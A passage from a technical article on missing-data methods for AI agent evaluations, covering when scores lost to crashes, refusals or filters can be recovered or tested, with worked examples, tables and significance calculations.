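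A model with a true score of 70% that lost half of its hard runs at random could produce the same log as A. Any procedure that uses only the log must give both models the same score, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. A hundred times as many runs would make the 70% estimate more precise, but it would still be ten points too high for A.

Mohan and Pearl give a general theorem that a variable's distribution cannot be recovered if the variable and its own missingness indicator are neighbours in the graph, even after holding other variables fixed. Their example is an income survey in which the richest and poorest people are reluctant to answer. Even an infinite sample would not reveal the true distribution of incomes.

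The theorem also counts two variables as neighbours if they share an unrecorded common cause, so it covers more than literal self-censoring. In the graph for memory crashes, for example, the success rate with ample memory cannot be recovered unless someone records the agent's strategy.

The theorem relies only on the assumptions encoded in the graph. Further information can sometimes make a self-censored score recoverable. Mohan and Pearl require a fully recorded variable that is associated with the score but is linked to whether the score is missing only through the score itself. A record of an agent's partial progress might meet this requirement.

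*Selecting among Missingness Models for Sequential Outcomes with Nonignorable Nonresponse* (Wang, Liu and Luo, 2026) extends this idea to two successive outcomes, each of which may be missing for reasons that depend on its own value. The recorded variables have to be informative enough. In one of the paper's models, if all variables are discrete, the recorded variables must take at least as many values as the later outcome, and the pattern of outcomes must differ sufficiently between those values. Recovery also requires assumptions about which variables affect whether each outcome is missing, so it still depends on the graph.

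### Colluders and the completeness result

For a graph with many incomplete variables, an analyst would like a rule that settles the question without a new derivation. Nabi, Bhattacharya and Shpitser (2020), in *Full Law Identification in Graphical Models of Missing Data*, prove one for the full law, which is the joint distribution of all the true values and all the missingness indicators. If every common cause is in the data, the full law is recoverable exactly when the graph contains neither of two patterns:

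- Self-censoring: Y₁ → R₁.
- A colluder, in which a variable and its indicator both affect the indicator of another variable: Y₁ → R₂ ← R₁.

*Identification In Missing Data Models Represented By Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2019) had already shown that either pattern blocks recovery of the full law. The 2020 result is complete because it shows that nothing else blocks recovery, provided that every combination of losses has some chance of occurring. If the graph has neither pattern, there is a formula for the full law, even where earlier algorithms had failed to find one.

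The paper also covers graphs with unrecorded common causes, where the full law is not recoverable if a path connects a variable to its own indicator and every variable in between is a collider. The shortest such path is an unrecorded common cause of the two, with no other variable in between.

A colluder makes the full law unrecoverable because some of the loss rates it involves cannot be estimated from the log. Suppose that accidents remove some verdicts under condition 1, and that the grader's chance of giving a readable verdict under condition 2 depends on both how good the first output was and whether the grader assessed it. For tasks with no first verdict, the log does not show whether the first output was right, so nobody can estimate how its quality affected the chance of losing the second verdict.

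An evaluator usually needs only the target law, the joint distribution of the true values without the indicators. A colluder may leave that recoverable. Suppose there are 400 tasks and accidents remove the first verdict from 100 of them at random. The other 300 look like this:

| First verdict | Tasks | Second verdict recorded | Successes among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 180 | 150 | 120 (80%) |
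| Failure | 120 | 40 | 8 (20%) |

The first outputs succeed 60% of the time. If the second loss has no other link to the second outcome, the success rate under condition 2 is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20%, or 56%. The complete-case score for condition 2 would be 128/190, or 67.4%.

This calculation leaves out the second verdicts from the 100 tasks that have no first verdict, although those verdicts are genuine. Using them without knowing how they were selected could bring the bias back. Karvanen and Tikka found such a bias in a simulation with a colluder. When they kept all the recorded values and used the missingness indicators in the imputation, the average of the second variable came out 0.29 too low. Imputation had no bias when they first deleted the second value wherever the first was missing.

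Karvanen and Tikka note that no known condition is both necessary and sufficient for recovering the target law. Guo and Nabi provide an algorithm that looks for a way to estimate each loss rate in turn, and an R package that calculates the weights. The algorithm can also identify individual quantities that are recoverable when the whole target law is not. In one of their examples with a colluder-like obstacle, the average of one variable is recoverable but the averages of the others are not. Similarly, an evaluator who cares about only one evaluation condition might be able to recover its average score even when the averages for other conditions are not recoverable.

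In Guo and Nabi's simulations, two popular imputation programs and complete-case analysis all gave biased averages under three MNAR graphs, and the bias did not shrink as the sample grew from 500 to 8,000. They also tested a regression coefficient under the simplest of these graphs. The 95% confidence intervals from one imputation program contained the true value 75% of the time with 500 records but only 6% of the time with 8,000, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. The intervals from Guo and Nabi's method contained the true value close to 95% of the time throughout, but their method had the advantage of being given the correct graph.

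### Tasks that never produce a score

All the formulas above require positivity, meaning every kind of run must have some chance of being kept. If a model refuses every task in a stratum, the stratified formula has no runs from which to compute that stratum's success rate, and inverse probability weighting divides by zero. Even if the task family fully explained Claude Fable 5's refusals in *DISCERN*, we could not estimate from the log how well the model would have done in the 12 families it refused entirely.

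An evaluator can merge a family that has no scores with a similar one that has some. The formula then gives an answer, but it assumes that the model would have done equally well on both. Or the evaluator can narrow the target quantity to the families that the model sometimes answers. When comparing models, the evaluator has to leave out the same families for every model.

Positivity often conflicts with the assumption that the recorded variables explain the losses. Narrower strata make that assumption more believable because the tasks within them are more alike, but they also leave more strata with few scores or none. If only one of 200 hard runs survived, the model's estimated success rate on hard tasks would be either 0% or 100%, depending on that run. If hard tasks made up half the test, that one result would change the estimated overall score by 50 points. In Eisner's test, each of the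 14 puzzles that Claude Fable 5.1 answered would have to represent about 43 puzzles.

More attempts help if a task has a small chance of producing a score, but not if a filter blocks it every time. After five refusals in a row, an evaluator can't be sure which is the case.

*Recursive Equations For Imputation Of Missing Not At Random Data* (2025) gives an algorithm that can recover the full law for some graphs even if certain combinations of recorded and missing variables never appear. This may help when a log has several incomplete variables. If a family of tasks has no recorded scores, the algorithm cannot recover them unless the graph links that family to something else in the log.

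### What survives self-censoring

A comparison between models may be recoverable even when a model's success rate is not. A model's odds of success are its number of successes divided by its number of failures, and the odds ratio is one model's odds divided by the other's. Epidemiologists rely on the odds ratio in case-control studies because selecting people according to whether they have a disease does not bias it. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, explain that the same holds when records go missing because of the outcome.

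Suppose that models C and D have true success rates of 60% and 40%. For both models, the log keeps 90% of successes and 50% of failures. Out of 1,000 runs each:

| | Model C | Model D | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True successes / failures | 600 / 400 | 400 / 600 | 1.5 / 0.667 = 2.25 |
| Kept successes / failures | 540 / 200 | 360 / 300 | 2.7 / 1.2 = 2.25 |
| True success rate | 60% | 40% | |
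| Complete-case score | 73.0% | 54.5% | |

The losses multiply each model's odds of success by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so the factor cancels when we divide C's odds by D's. Both complete-case scores are far too high, and the gap between them has shrunk from 20 points to 18.4, but the ranking and the odds ratio are correct. An evaluator who knew only that the losses worked in the same way for both models could report that C's odds of success were 2.25 times D's, but not how often either model succeeds.

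This protection generally fails when the losses depend on the model as well as the outcome. If D's agent stops without crashing when it gets stuck, the log might keep 90% of its failures too. D would then have 360 successes and 540 failures, and the odds ratio would rise to 4.05. C would appear much further ahead, although neither model's ability had changed.

Bartlett and colleagues identify an exception in which the surviving runs still give the correct odds ratio. This happens when the chance of keeping a run is the product of a factor that depends only on the model and a factor that depends only on the outcome. For example, D might also lose half of all its runs to a rate limit, whatever their outcome. It would keep 180 successes and 150 failures, so its odds would still be 1.2. The odds ratio is distorted when the outcome affects the losses more strongly for one model than for the other,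 as when only one of them crashes if it gets stuck.

If the chance of losing a run depends on both its outcome and the task's difficulty, Bartlett and colleagues' results support comparing the models within each difficulty level. A single odds ratio across all tasks could still be wrong.

Pass/fail scoring can also weaken the protection. Many tests reduce a finer measure, such as the share of checks a program passes, to a pass or fail. An agent that is nowhere near a solution may crash more often than one that narrowly misses. The chance of losing a run then depends on how badly it fails as well as whether it fails.

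Suppose the log keeps 90% of successes, 70% of near misses and 30% of complete failures, for both models:

| Out of 100 runs | Successes | Near misses | Complete failures | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, started | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60/40 = 1.5 |
| Model C, kept | 54 | 21 | 3 | 54/24 = 2.25 |
| Model D, started | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40/60 = 0.667 |
| Model D, kept | 36 | 7 | 15 | 36/22 = 1.64 |

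The rule is the same for both models, but the odds ratio falls from 2.25 to about 1.4 because most of D's failures are the kind that tends to go missing. The error is large because the example makes the two models fail in very different ways.

The bias may be smaller in practice. Cornish, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome*, ran simulations modelled on a British study of smoking in pregnancy and depression in the children at 18. When the mother's smoking and the child's underlying depression score separately affected whether the outcome was missing, the bias was generally small unless the score had a strong effect. When the score's effect on missingness also differed between smokers' and non-smokers' children, the error in the log odds ratio ranged from 7% with a fifth of the outcomes missing to 34% with four-fifths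 missing. Cornish and colleagues think such a difference would be hard to rule out in practice, and recommend imputation if the data include a good predictor of the missing outcome.

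## Which assumptions about dropped runs can the log refute?

If each run has one score and the log records everything else, no log can contradict the claim that the lost scores are missing at random. Mohan and Pearl show this for a single incomplete variable with nothing else in the log. The argument is the same with a stratum S, such as a difficulty level. Suppose the claim is true, so that within each stratum the true outcome Y is unrelated to the missingness indicator R. Then

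$$
\begin{aligned}
P(Y, R \mid S) &= P(Y \mid S, R)\,P(R \mid S) \\
&= P(Y \mid S, R=1)\,P(R \mid S) \\
&= P(Y^* \mid S, R=1)\,P(R \mid S)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds for any data, the second uses the claim, and the third replaces the true outcome with the recorded score. The last line uses only quantities from the log, so for any log, some set of true outcomes fits both the log and the claim. Checking whether Y and R are unrelated in this reconstruction would be pointless, because the second line assumes they are.

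For example, model A's log shows 100 scored hard runs, 30 of which succeeded, and another 100 hard runs that were lost. The log is equally consistent with the claim that 30 of the lost runs would have succeeded and the claim that none would have. More runs would not change this.

Mohan and Pearl prove more generally that no log can refute the claim that a score is unrelated to its own indicator, even when the analyst holds other variables fixed. Those variables can be fully recorded, or partly recorded if the analyst also holds their indicators fixed.

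MCAR is easier to refute because it also requires losses to be unrelated to the recorded variables. According to Mohan and Pearl, a log can contradict MCAR if it contains at least one variable besides the incomplete score. Model A lost 10 of 200 easy runs and 100 of 200 hard ones, which rules out MCAR. But this difference doesn't show whether the lost hard runs were like the hard runs that remained. Equal loss rates don't establish MCAR either, since a model that loses a tenth of its runs at every difficulty level may be losing only runs in which it failed the task.

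Loss rates can also refute a particular graph. Suppose the only arrow into R comes from the difficulty rating. If hard runs go missing twice as often under one prompt as under another, the graph also needs an arrow from the prompt to R. Once the analyst adds that arrow and also stratifies by prompt, the assumption is again that losses are MAR given everything in the log, and the log cannot refute that.

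### What a second score adds

When two or more variables are incomplete, MAR as Mohan and Pearl define it always has consequences that can be tested against the log. *On the Testability of Models with Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2014) gives sufficient conditions for such tests, strengthening those already available. An evaluator who has repeated each task can get a second incomplete variable by rearranging the log so that each row is a task instead of a run. The row then contains the scores Y₁ and Y₂ and the indicators R₁ and R₂ for the task's two attempts.

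Under Mohan and Pearl's rule, an independence in the graph is testable if the analyst can hold fixed the missingness indicators of all the incomplete variables involved without opening a path that would break the independence. A fully recorded variable needs no indicator. Three forms of independence satisfy the rule. In the table, V and W are incomplete variables, and Z is whatever else the analyst holds fixed, here the stratum.

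| Testable form | Applied to two attempts at each task, within a stratum | What a violation would refute |
|---|---|---|
| $V \perp W \mid Z, R_V, R_W, R_Z$ | Among tasks with both scores, success on the first attempt does not predict success on the second | The stratum captures all differences in difficulty |
| $V \perp R_W \mid Z, R_V, R_Z$ | Among tasks with a first score, success on the first attempt does not predict whether the second is missing | Losses are MAR within the stratum |
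| $R_V \perp R_W \mid Z, R_Z$ | A missing first score does not predict a missing second score | The stratum captures everything that makes some tasks lose more runs than others |

MAR implies only the form in the middle row, which also applies with the two attempts swapped. The other two forms can fail under MAR because tasks within a stratum may differ in difficulty without this affecting which runs are lost, and a filter that reacts to wording may block both attempts at some tasks that are no harder than the rest.

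The log doesn't record how a lost run would have scored, so the middle test compares the first attempt's score with the second attempt's missingness indicator. This is informative because anything about the shared task that makes the second attempt likely to go missing also made the first likely to go missing, as long as both ran under the same condition.

For example, suppose a stratum contains 1,000 tasks, all rated "hard", but half are much harder than the others. On the easier half, the agent would succeed in 50% of runs if none were dropped, but 20% are dropped. On the harder half, it would succeed in 10%, but 80% are dropped. The log does not show which half a task belongs to.

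| First attempt | Tasks | Second attempt missing |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 210 | 48 (22.9%) |
| Failure | 290 | 112 (38.6%) |
| Missing | 500 | 340 (68.0%) |

If losses were MAR within the stratum, the first two percentages would be equal apart from chance. The difference between them refutes MAR. The scored runs succeed 42% of the time (210 of 500), but the true rate is 30%, and stratifying by the difficulty rating would not correct this error.

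The last row shows that lost runs also cluster by task. That alone would not refute MAR, because the tasks that lose many runs might have been no harder than the others.

### What the test cannot see

The test can miss self-censoring completely. Suppose instead that a stratum has 400 equally difficult tasks, and every attempt has a 30% chance of success. Runs crash at the same rates as in the earlier self-censoring example, where model A lost 10 of 60 successful runs and 90 of 140 failing ones.

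| First attempt | Tasks | Second attempt missing |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Failure | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Missing | 200 | 100 (50%) |

The log passes the test perfectly, even though the complete-case score is 50% and the true rate is 30%. The second attempt is independent of the first, so nothing that happened in the first affects whether the second crashes. The same is true whenever the stratum is a single task and the attempts are independent. The implication then holds by design, however strongly a run's outcome affects its own chance of being lost, so a pass is no evidence against self-censoring.

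This can mislead an analyst who responds to a failed test by narrowing the strata. Suppose a log covers 2,000 tasks, half with a 50% chance of success and half with a 10% chance, and keeps every success but loses half of the failures. In the pooled data, the second attempt is missing for 28% of tasks after a success and 38% after a failure, so the test refutes MAR. With many attempts at each task, the analyst could compare attempts within each task, and the association between one attempt's result and whether the next is missing would disappear, but the scores would still be wrong. Tasks with a true success rate of 50% would score 67%, those with a rate of 10% would score 18%, and the average would be 42% instead of 30%.

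In the example with 1,000 hard tasks, comparing attempts within each task would have removed both the association and the bias, because the losses depended only on the task. The two cases fail in the same way on the pooled data and pass when each task is its own stratum, so the analyst can't tell from the log which one applies.

If the test fails even within a single task, the attempts are not independent. Perhaps an agent found half-finished code from its previous attempt, or a slow provider caused both failures and losses for an hour. This result doesn't test for self-censoring either.

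### When the second stage depends on the first result

Some graphs have testable consequences that Mohan and Pearl's rule misses. Nabi and Bhattacharya demonstrate this with two incomplete variables, where the recorded value of the first affects whether the second gets recorded, as in a staged evaluation.

Suppose an agent drafts a software repair, a second model grades the draft, and the agent then finishes the repair. To save money, the evaluator continues with a random 75% of the drafts that passed, 25% of those that failed, and 50% of those with unreadable verdicts. Y₁ is whether the draft was good, and Y₂ is whether the finished repair would work. The evaluator thinks unreadable verdicts are accidents. If so, R₁ is unrelated to Y₂, meaning drafts with unreadable verdicts would lead to working repairs as often as the others.

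| Draft verdict | Drafts | Continued | Working repairs | Working repairs after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 480 | 360 | 288 | 384 of 480 |
| Fail | 320 | 80 | 24 | 96 of 320 |
| Unreadable | 200 | 100 | 60 | 120 of 200 |

A difference in success rates between finished repairs with readable and unreadable draft verdicts does not refute the assumption that verdicts become unreadable by accident. In this example the unreadable verdicts are accidents, yet finished repairs work 70.9% of the time (312 of 440) when the draft verdict is readable and 60% of the time when it is unreadable. The rates differ because, when the verdict was readable, the evaluator continued with most of the good drafts and few of the bad ones.

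In the graph, R₂ is a collider:

R₁ → R₂ ← Y₁* ← Y₁ → Y₂

Comparing only finished repairs holds R₂ fixed at 1, which opens this path. The claim is therefore not testable under Mohan and Pearl's rule, which requires the analyst to hold R₂ fixed without opening a path.

Nabi and Bhattacharya avoid this problem with inverse probability weighting, here based on the chance that the evaluator would continue with each kind of draft. The last column shows estimates of what the log would have contained if the evaluator had continued with every draft. In these estimates, repairs work in 480 of 800 cases with a readable verdict and 120 of 200 with an unreadable one, which is 60% in both groups. If only 40 of the 100 continued drafts with unreadable verdicts had led to working repairs, the rates would have been 60% and 40%, and the claim would have been false.

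Restrictions that appear only after this kind of reweighting are called Verma constraints, after Thomas Verma, who described them with Pearl in 1990. There must be one here, because the staged graph has too few unknowns to reproduce every possible log, so some logs would contradict it. With two pass/fail scores, the log has eight independent shares, as in the count for the crossed graph, but the staged graph has only seven unknowns. Three are for the joint distribution of Y₁ and Y₂, one is for the chance of an unreadable verdict, and three are for the chances of continuing after a pass, a fail or an unreadable verdict.

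Nabi and Bhattacharya prove that the same approach works for any number of stages, provided that whether each score is missing depends only on data logged in earlier stages. This assumption is safe when the evaluator's software selects which tasks continue, but much less safe when second-stage scores also go missing because the agent crashes.

This test can detect some self-censoring. If the grader gives unreadable verdicts more often on bad drafts, the drafts with unreadable verdicts will be worse on average, and fewer of their repairs will work. Repeated attempts can't show this because each one starts afresh, while the second stage here builds on the same draft. The test works only if draft quality affects the finished repair. A failed test also doesn't show that draft quality caused the unreadable verdicts, since a confusing task could cause both unreadable verdicts and bad repairs.

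### Models that fit every log

Adding one arrow to the staged graph gives the permutation model, which no log can refute. This model, introduced by the statistician James Robins in 1997, also lets the loss of the first score depend on the true second outcome. In the repair example, the chance of an unreadable verdict could then differ between drafts that would lead to working repairs and drafts that would not. That chance now takes two values instead of one, so the model has eight unknowns, which can be set to fit any log. Statisticians call such a model saturated.

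The no-self-censoring model is also saturated. In this model, whether a score is missing can depend on the other score and on whether the other score is missing, but not directly on the score itself. The crossed graph is a special case of it.

| Model for two pass/fail scores | What can affect whether a score is missing | Unknowns | Restrictions on the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAR within a stratum, as Mohan and Pearl define it | Whether the other score is missing | 6 | 2 |
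| Staged | For the second score, the recorded first result or its absence | 7 | 1 |
| Crossed | The other true score | 7 | 1 |
| Permutation | For the first score, the true second outcome; for the second, the recorded first result or its absence | 8 | 0 |
| No self-censoring | The other true score, and whether it is missing | 8 | 0 |

The log determines all eight unknowns in these saturated models, including the strength of each link, so a special case that sets one link to zero is testable. If the strength calculated from the log is clearly not zero, the special case is wrong.

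In the crossed grading example, the log had both scores for 464 tasks, one score for 412 and neither for 124. Under the crossed graph, the two losses are unrelated once the true scores are fixed, so an analyst can use the first two counts to predict how many tasks have neither score. The prediction is 124, so the graph fits the log.

Suppose the log had instead contained 200 tasks with neither score. The crossed graph would then be wrong. The no-self-censoring model would still fit, because it allows a lost verdict under one condition to make a lost verdict under the other more likely, here with an odds ratio of 200/124, or about 1.6. Its estimates of the two success rates would be about 57% and 47%, compared with 60% and 50% before. Nothing else in the log could be used to check whether these estimates are right.

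A special case that passes its test therefore still relies on the untestable assumptions of the larger model. In the repair example, equal success rates after reweighting support the claim that unreadable verdicts are unrelated to the final result, but they do not show that, among repairs with the same final result, unreadable verdicts are unrelated to draft quality.

When a test refutes a graph, the log may not show which graph should replace it. If first-attempt success predicts whether the second attempt is missing, there could be an arrow to R₂ from the recorded result Y₁* or from the true outcome Y₁. An evaluator who uses the log to decide on second attempts creates an arrow from Y₁*, while a property of the run that affects the grading of both attempts could create one from Y₁. The difference matters for tasks with no first score, where the true outcome could still affect whether the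 second attempt is missing but a recorded result could not. The log can't show which arrow is right because the first outcomes of those tasks are unknown.

The choice can determine whether recovery is possible. Nabi and Bhattacharya consider a graph in which whether the first score is missing depends on the true second score, and whether the second is missing depends on both the true first score and whether the first is missing. They construct two sets of probabilities that fit this graph and produce identical logs. The second score equals 1 in 20% of cases under one set and about 27% under the other.

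### The dispute over testing MAR

Whether observed data can refute the assumption that data are missing at random (MAR) depends on which definition of MAR is used. Mohan and Pearl, using one definition, call one of their theorems "MAR is Testable". Donald Rubin, who introduced the term, and his coauthors Bojinov and Pillai use a different definition in *Diagnosing missing always at random in multivariate data* (2017), and correctly write that observed data alone can't falsify MAR.

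Rubin defines MAR in terms of an event, the particular pattern of recorded and missing values in one data set. The data are MAR if the probability of that pattern, given the recorded values, would have been the same whatever the missing values were. Mohan and Pearl define MAR in terms of variables, requiring all the incomplete variables to be independent of all the missingness indicators given the fully recorded variables.

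Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that even writers who cited Rubin's definition often used a different one. They distinguish "realised MAR", which is Rubin's condition for the data set at hand, from "everywhere MAR", which requires the condition to hold for every data set that could have arisen. They illustrate the confusion with an exchange between the statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Peter Diggle about a variable whose value affected its chance of being recorded, but which happened to have no missing values. Heitjan called the data MAR, and Diggle disagreed. The equivalent in an evaluation would be an agent that tends to crash when it is stuck but happened to finish every run.

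Even everywhere MAR is a weaker condition than Mohan and Pearl's version of MAR, as the staged evaluation shows. Whether the evaluator continues with a draft depends only on the verdict, Y₁, if there is one, and on nothing if there isn't. The losses never depend on anything missing from the log, so they are everywhere MAR. But they violate Mohan and Pearl's definition, because Y₁ is an incomplete variable and affects R₂. Their test would reject MAR decisively, since the second score is missing for 25% of drafts that passed and 75% of those that failed. Yet reweighting recovers the correct success rate of 60%.

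Mohan and Pearl defend their definition on the practical grounds that scientific knowledge rarely takes the form of an independence that holds between events but not between variables. This is plausible for a survey, where nobody planned the gaps, but less convincing for an AI evaluation, where software often decides what to run next from recorded results, for example by stopping after a success. If the graph omits those decisions, a test of the log will reject MAR because of a rule that the evaluator wrote.

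The log cannot refute MAR under the event-based definition, because that definition lets the loss of each score depend on the other score whenever the other is recorded. For two pass/fail scores, the model has three unknowns for the true scores and five for the losses. These eight unknowns match the eight independent proportions in the log, so the model is saturated. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) cites a 1997 theorem by Robins and Richard Gill that extends this to any data with finitely many possible values, so every such log has an explanation in which the losses are MAR.

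If repairs worked 60% of the time after readable verdicts and 40% after unreadable ones, the log could still be everywhere MAR. That would require the chance of an unreadable verdict to depend on whether the finished repair worked, but only in cases where the evaluator went on to finish it. The grader reads the draft before any repair is finished, so the order of the stages rules this explanation out. This is why the staged graph is testable even though event-based MAR in general is not.

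Bojinov and colleagues instead make MAR testable by adding conditions. If the data are everywhere MAR, the rows are interchangeable, and the missingness indicators are independent of one another given the true values, then whether a value is missing can depend only on fully recorded variables. We can use the log to test this, but if the test fails, we can't tell which of these assumptions is false.

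Bojinov and colleagues simulated a case that resembles an adaptive retry rule, in which losses depend on the values of other variables only when those values are recorded. They compared it with a case in which losses depend on the true values whether or not they are recorded. With 500 records, one of their tests rejected the assumptions in 99% of the simulated data sets in each case, although the losses in the first case were everywhere MAR. They explain that the data can't distinguish the two cases, and they recommend treating a rejection as a reason to look more closely at the variables involved, rather than as proof that the losses are MNAR.

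*Can one assess whether missing data are missing at random* (2006) had already given the testable assumption a separate name, MAR+. MAR+ always implies MAR, but MAR implies MAR+ only under conditions that the paper considers often plausible. Mohan and Pearl say that their definition is identical to the one tested there. The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics and disagree mainly about which assumption should be called MAR and is worth an analyst's attention.

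MAR may also be a stronger assumption than an analyst needs. Morikawa and colleagues study a weaker condition, completion-invariant missingness, under which errors in different groups of records cancel. Suppose an evaluation has three stages, each with an independent 50% chance of success. A third of the tasks keep all three scores, a third lose only the last, and a third lose the last two. Among tasks that lose only the last score, 75% would have succeeded at the third stage, and among those that lose two, 25% would have. A method that assumes MAR would estimate 50% for both groups, but its errors would cancel and the overall average would be right. No test could detect the errors, because the log would look exactly as if the losses were MCAR.

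Morikawa and colleagues also propose a test of their condition. The test requires the analyst to specify a model for the joint distribution of all the true values, and even then some violations are undetectable from the data. If each run has only one score that can go missing, the condition is equivalent to MAR, so the original limit still applies.

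## How is such a test carried out?

An evaluator who has run each task at least twice can test whether lost runs are missing at random (MAR) within a stratum with little more than a table of counts. Most of the work is deciding beforehand what counts as a lost run and finding all of them.

1. Fix the target quantity, which settles the value of R for each stop reason. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, treats a run that exhausts its budget as an observed failure, so R = 1.
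2. Recover every run that the evaluator started, with its stop reason. *AGIBenchmark* checks its summaries against a ledger of all 1,080 assigned runs, which separates completed failures, infrastructure terminations and runs that never started.
3. Draw at least two rival graphs before looking at any scores.
4. List the testable implications of each graph, especially those on which the graphs differ.
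5. Choose the statistic and the significance level, and calculate how large a problem the test could detect.
6. Run the test on every task that has the values it needs.
7. If the test fails, add the missing arrow or variable. Test the revised graph on new attempts if possible, because a graph revised to fit one log will naturally fit that log.

Step 2 is harder than it looks. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, reruns replace the original runs. That is reasonable for scoring, but the test also needs each original, recorded as a separate attempt with R = 0. *SpatialBench* finds absent runs by comparing each log with a complete reference run, then inserts a failure record for each. The comparison is worth copying, but the analyst should set R to 0 for the inserted records. Some losses have no stop reason, such as the "soft refusals" described in *Log analysis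 is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). In a soft refusal, the model stops engaging without explanation and the benchmark records a failure, so the analyst can identify it only from the transcript.

Logs also mix trial runs with real ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends tagging each log as a debugging, development or final run. It also considers preregistration best practice. For AI evaluations, this means agreeing on the experiments and a draft report before setting up the model to be tested. Preregistration matters in step 3 because an analyst who has seen the scores could otherwise keep redefining the strata until the test passes.

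For step 6, Witte and colleagues recommend test-wise deletion, which leaves out of each test only the records that lack a value the test uses. They prefer this to discarding every incomplete record, which would have left only 78 of the 657 children in their subsample from a health study. Similarly, a missing token count is no reason to exclude a task from a test that doesn't use token counts. Filling in the missing scores first would be a mistake, because standard imputation assumes MAR, which is the claim being tested.

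### A worked test

Suppose an evaluator plans two attempts at every task, each in a fresh container, and the difficulty rating is the graph's only link between whether an attempt succeeds and whether its result is lost. In one stratum, 240 tasks have a scored first attempt.

| Second attempt | Tasks | First attempt succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Scored | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Dropped | 40 | 10 (25%) |

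If losses were MAR within the stratum, the two percentages would differ only by chance. Over all 240 tasks, 110 first attempts succeeded, or 45.8%. The standard error of the gap is therefore

$$
\sqrt{0.458 \times 0.542 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{200} + \tfrac{1}{40}\right)} = 0.086
$$

and z = 0.25/0.086, or about 2.9. A gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about four times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.004).

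The G² test, which Witte and colleagues describe for categorical data, compares the four counts with those expected if the rows did not differ. The statistic here is 8.8 with one degree of freedom (p ≈ 0.003). The test also works for scores with more than two categories. For continuous scores, a common choice is Fisher's z-test, which assumes a normal distribution. But if high scores go missing more often than low ones, the scores can't be normally distributed both among all the runs and among the kept ones.

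The result refutes the claim that losses are ignorable once the stratum is fixed. Tasks with the same rating still differ in some way related to both success and loss. The plan fixed the second attempt in advance and gave it a clean container, so the first result can't have caused the loss. The revised graph therefore needs an unrecorded feature of the task, with arrows to Y₁ and Y₂.

The test doesn't show how that feature leads to lost runs. Tasks that require large downloads may be both harder and more likely to exhaust the memory, in which case the graph needs an arrow from the feature to R. Or the feature may affect only success, while failing agents tend to crash, in which case the graph needs an arrow from Y to R. Both graphs would produce the same table, so the evaluator should keep both. If the feature is measurable, such as the memory that a reference solution needs, the evaluator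 can record it, split the stratum by it and test again. A pass would support the graph with an arrow from the feature to R over the original graph, but it would not rule out self-censoring.

If the evaluator had instead decided on second attempts after seeing the first results, the graph would need an arrow from the recorded score Y₁* to R₂.

The table also gives a rough estimate of the bias. First attempts succeeded on 45.8% of all 240 tasks but on 50% of the tasks whose second attempt was recorded. If losses depend only on the task, the complete-case score for second attempts is also about 4 points too high. The bias is larger if failing runs also crash more often.

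### Several runs of one task

The calculation above works because each task contributes one row. With more attempts, an analyst can form many pairs from each task, but these can't all be counted as independent.

If the 240 rows had come from only 48 tasks, with five rows each, and the five rows for a task always agreed, the log would effectively contain 48 observations. The gap would still be 25 points, but z would fall to 1.3 and p would rise to about 0.2.

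One remedy is to keep a single row per task, with the score of the first attempt and the number of later attempts that were lost. The analyst then shuffles the loss counts among the tasks in a stratum several thousand times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that produce an association at least as strong as the one in the real data. Unlike the z formula, this permutation test works even when only a few attempts are missing.

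Tasks can also be related. Ten questions about the same document may be hard for the same reason and trigger the same filter, so the analyst should treat them as one cluster. An outage can make runs fail for a batch of tasks that ran around the same time. Shuffling only among tasks that ran in the same period keeps the analyst from mistaking those failures for evidence that missingness depends on difficulty.

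### Many tests and several stop reasons

An evaluation of 19 agents with five strata allows 95 such tests. At the 5% level, about five would be significant by chance even if every loss were MAR. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests reduces the risk of such false positives, but it lowers the threshold to about 0.0005, and the result in the worked test would no longer be significant.

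Combining the strata is usually better. The analyst adds up the gaps across strata, weighting them by the number of dropped attempts, and still shuffles only within each stratum. This leaves one test per agent, based on all of that agent's tasks, but gaps in opposite directions can cancel.

The same cancellation can happen when one indicator covers several stop reasons. Suppose that 20 of the 40 dropped second attempts crashed and a filter blocked the other 20. The first attempt had succeeded on 5 of the 20 tasks with a crash and on 15 of the 20 with a block. The combined success rate is 20 out of 40, the same rate as among the 200 tasks with a scored second attempt, so the pooled test shows no difference. Compared separately with those 200 tasks, each group differs by 25 percentage points (p ≈ 0.03).

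If the losses depend only on the task, the overall score in this example is unbiased, but only because the two errors happen to cancel. A larger memory limit would prevent the crashes and leave only the filter's bias, and another model might lose runs to only one of the two causes. Using separate indicators for crashes and filter blocks keeps both problems visible.

### How large a problem could the test miss?

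A pass means little if the test had no chance of failing. Let $n$ be the number of tasks with a scored first attempt, $m$ the share of them that lost the second attempt, and $p$ the share of first attempts that succeeded. The smallest gap that a test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time is approximately

$$
2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n\,m\,(1-m)}}
$$

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% power. With 400 tasks, 5% of second attempts dropped and half of the first attempts successful, the gap has to be about 32 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. By the error identity, a gap of that size between kept and dropped runs would bias the score by 5% of 32, or 1.6 points.

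| Tasks | Second attempts dropped | Gap detected 80% of the time | Bias from such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 10% | 49 points | 4.9 points |
| 400 | 5% | 32 points | 1.6 points |
| 400 | 20% | 18 points | 3.5 points |
| 4,000 | 5% | 10 points | 0.5 points |

The first row has as many tasks as Terminal-Bench. The formula is rough with only nine dropped attempts, but an evaluator could easily miss a bias of nearly five points, which is enough to reorder many leaderboards.

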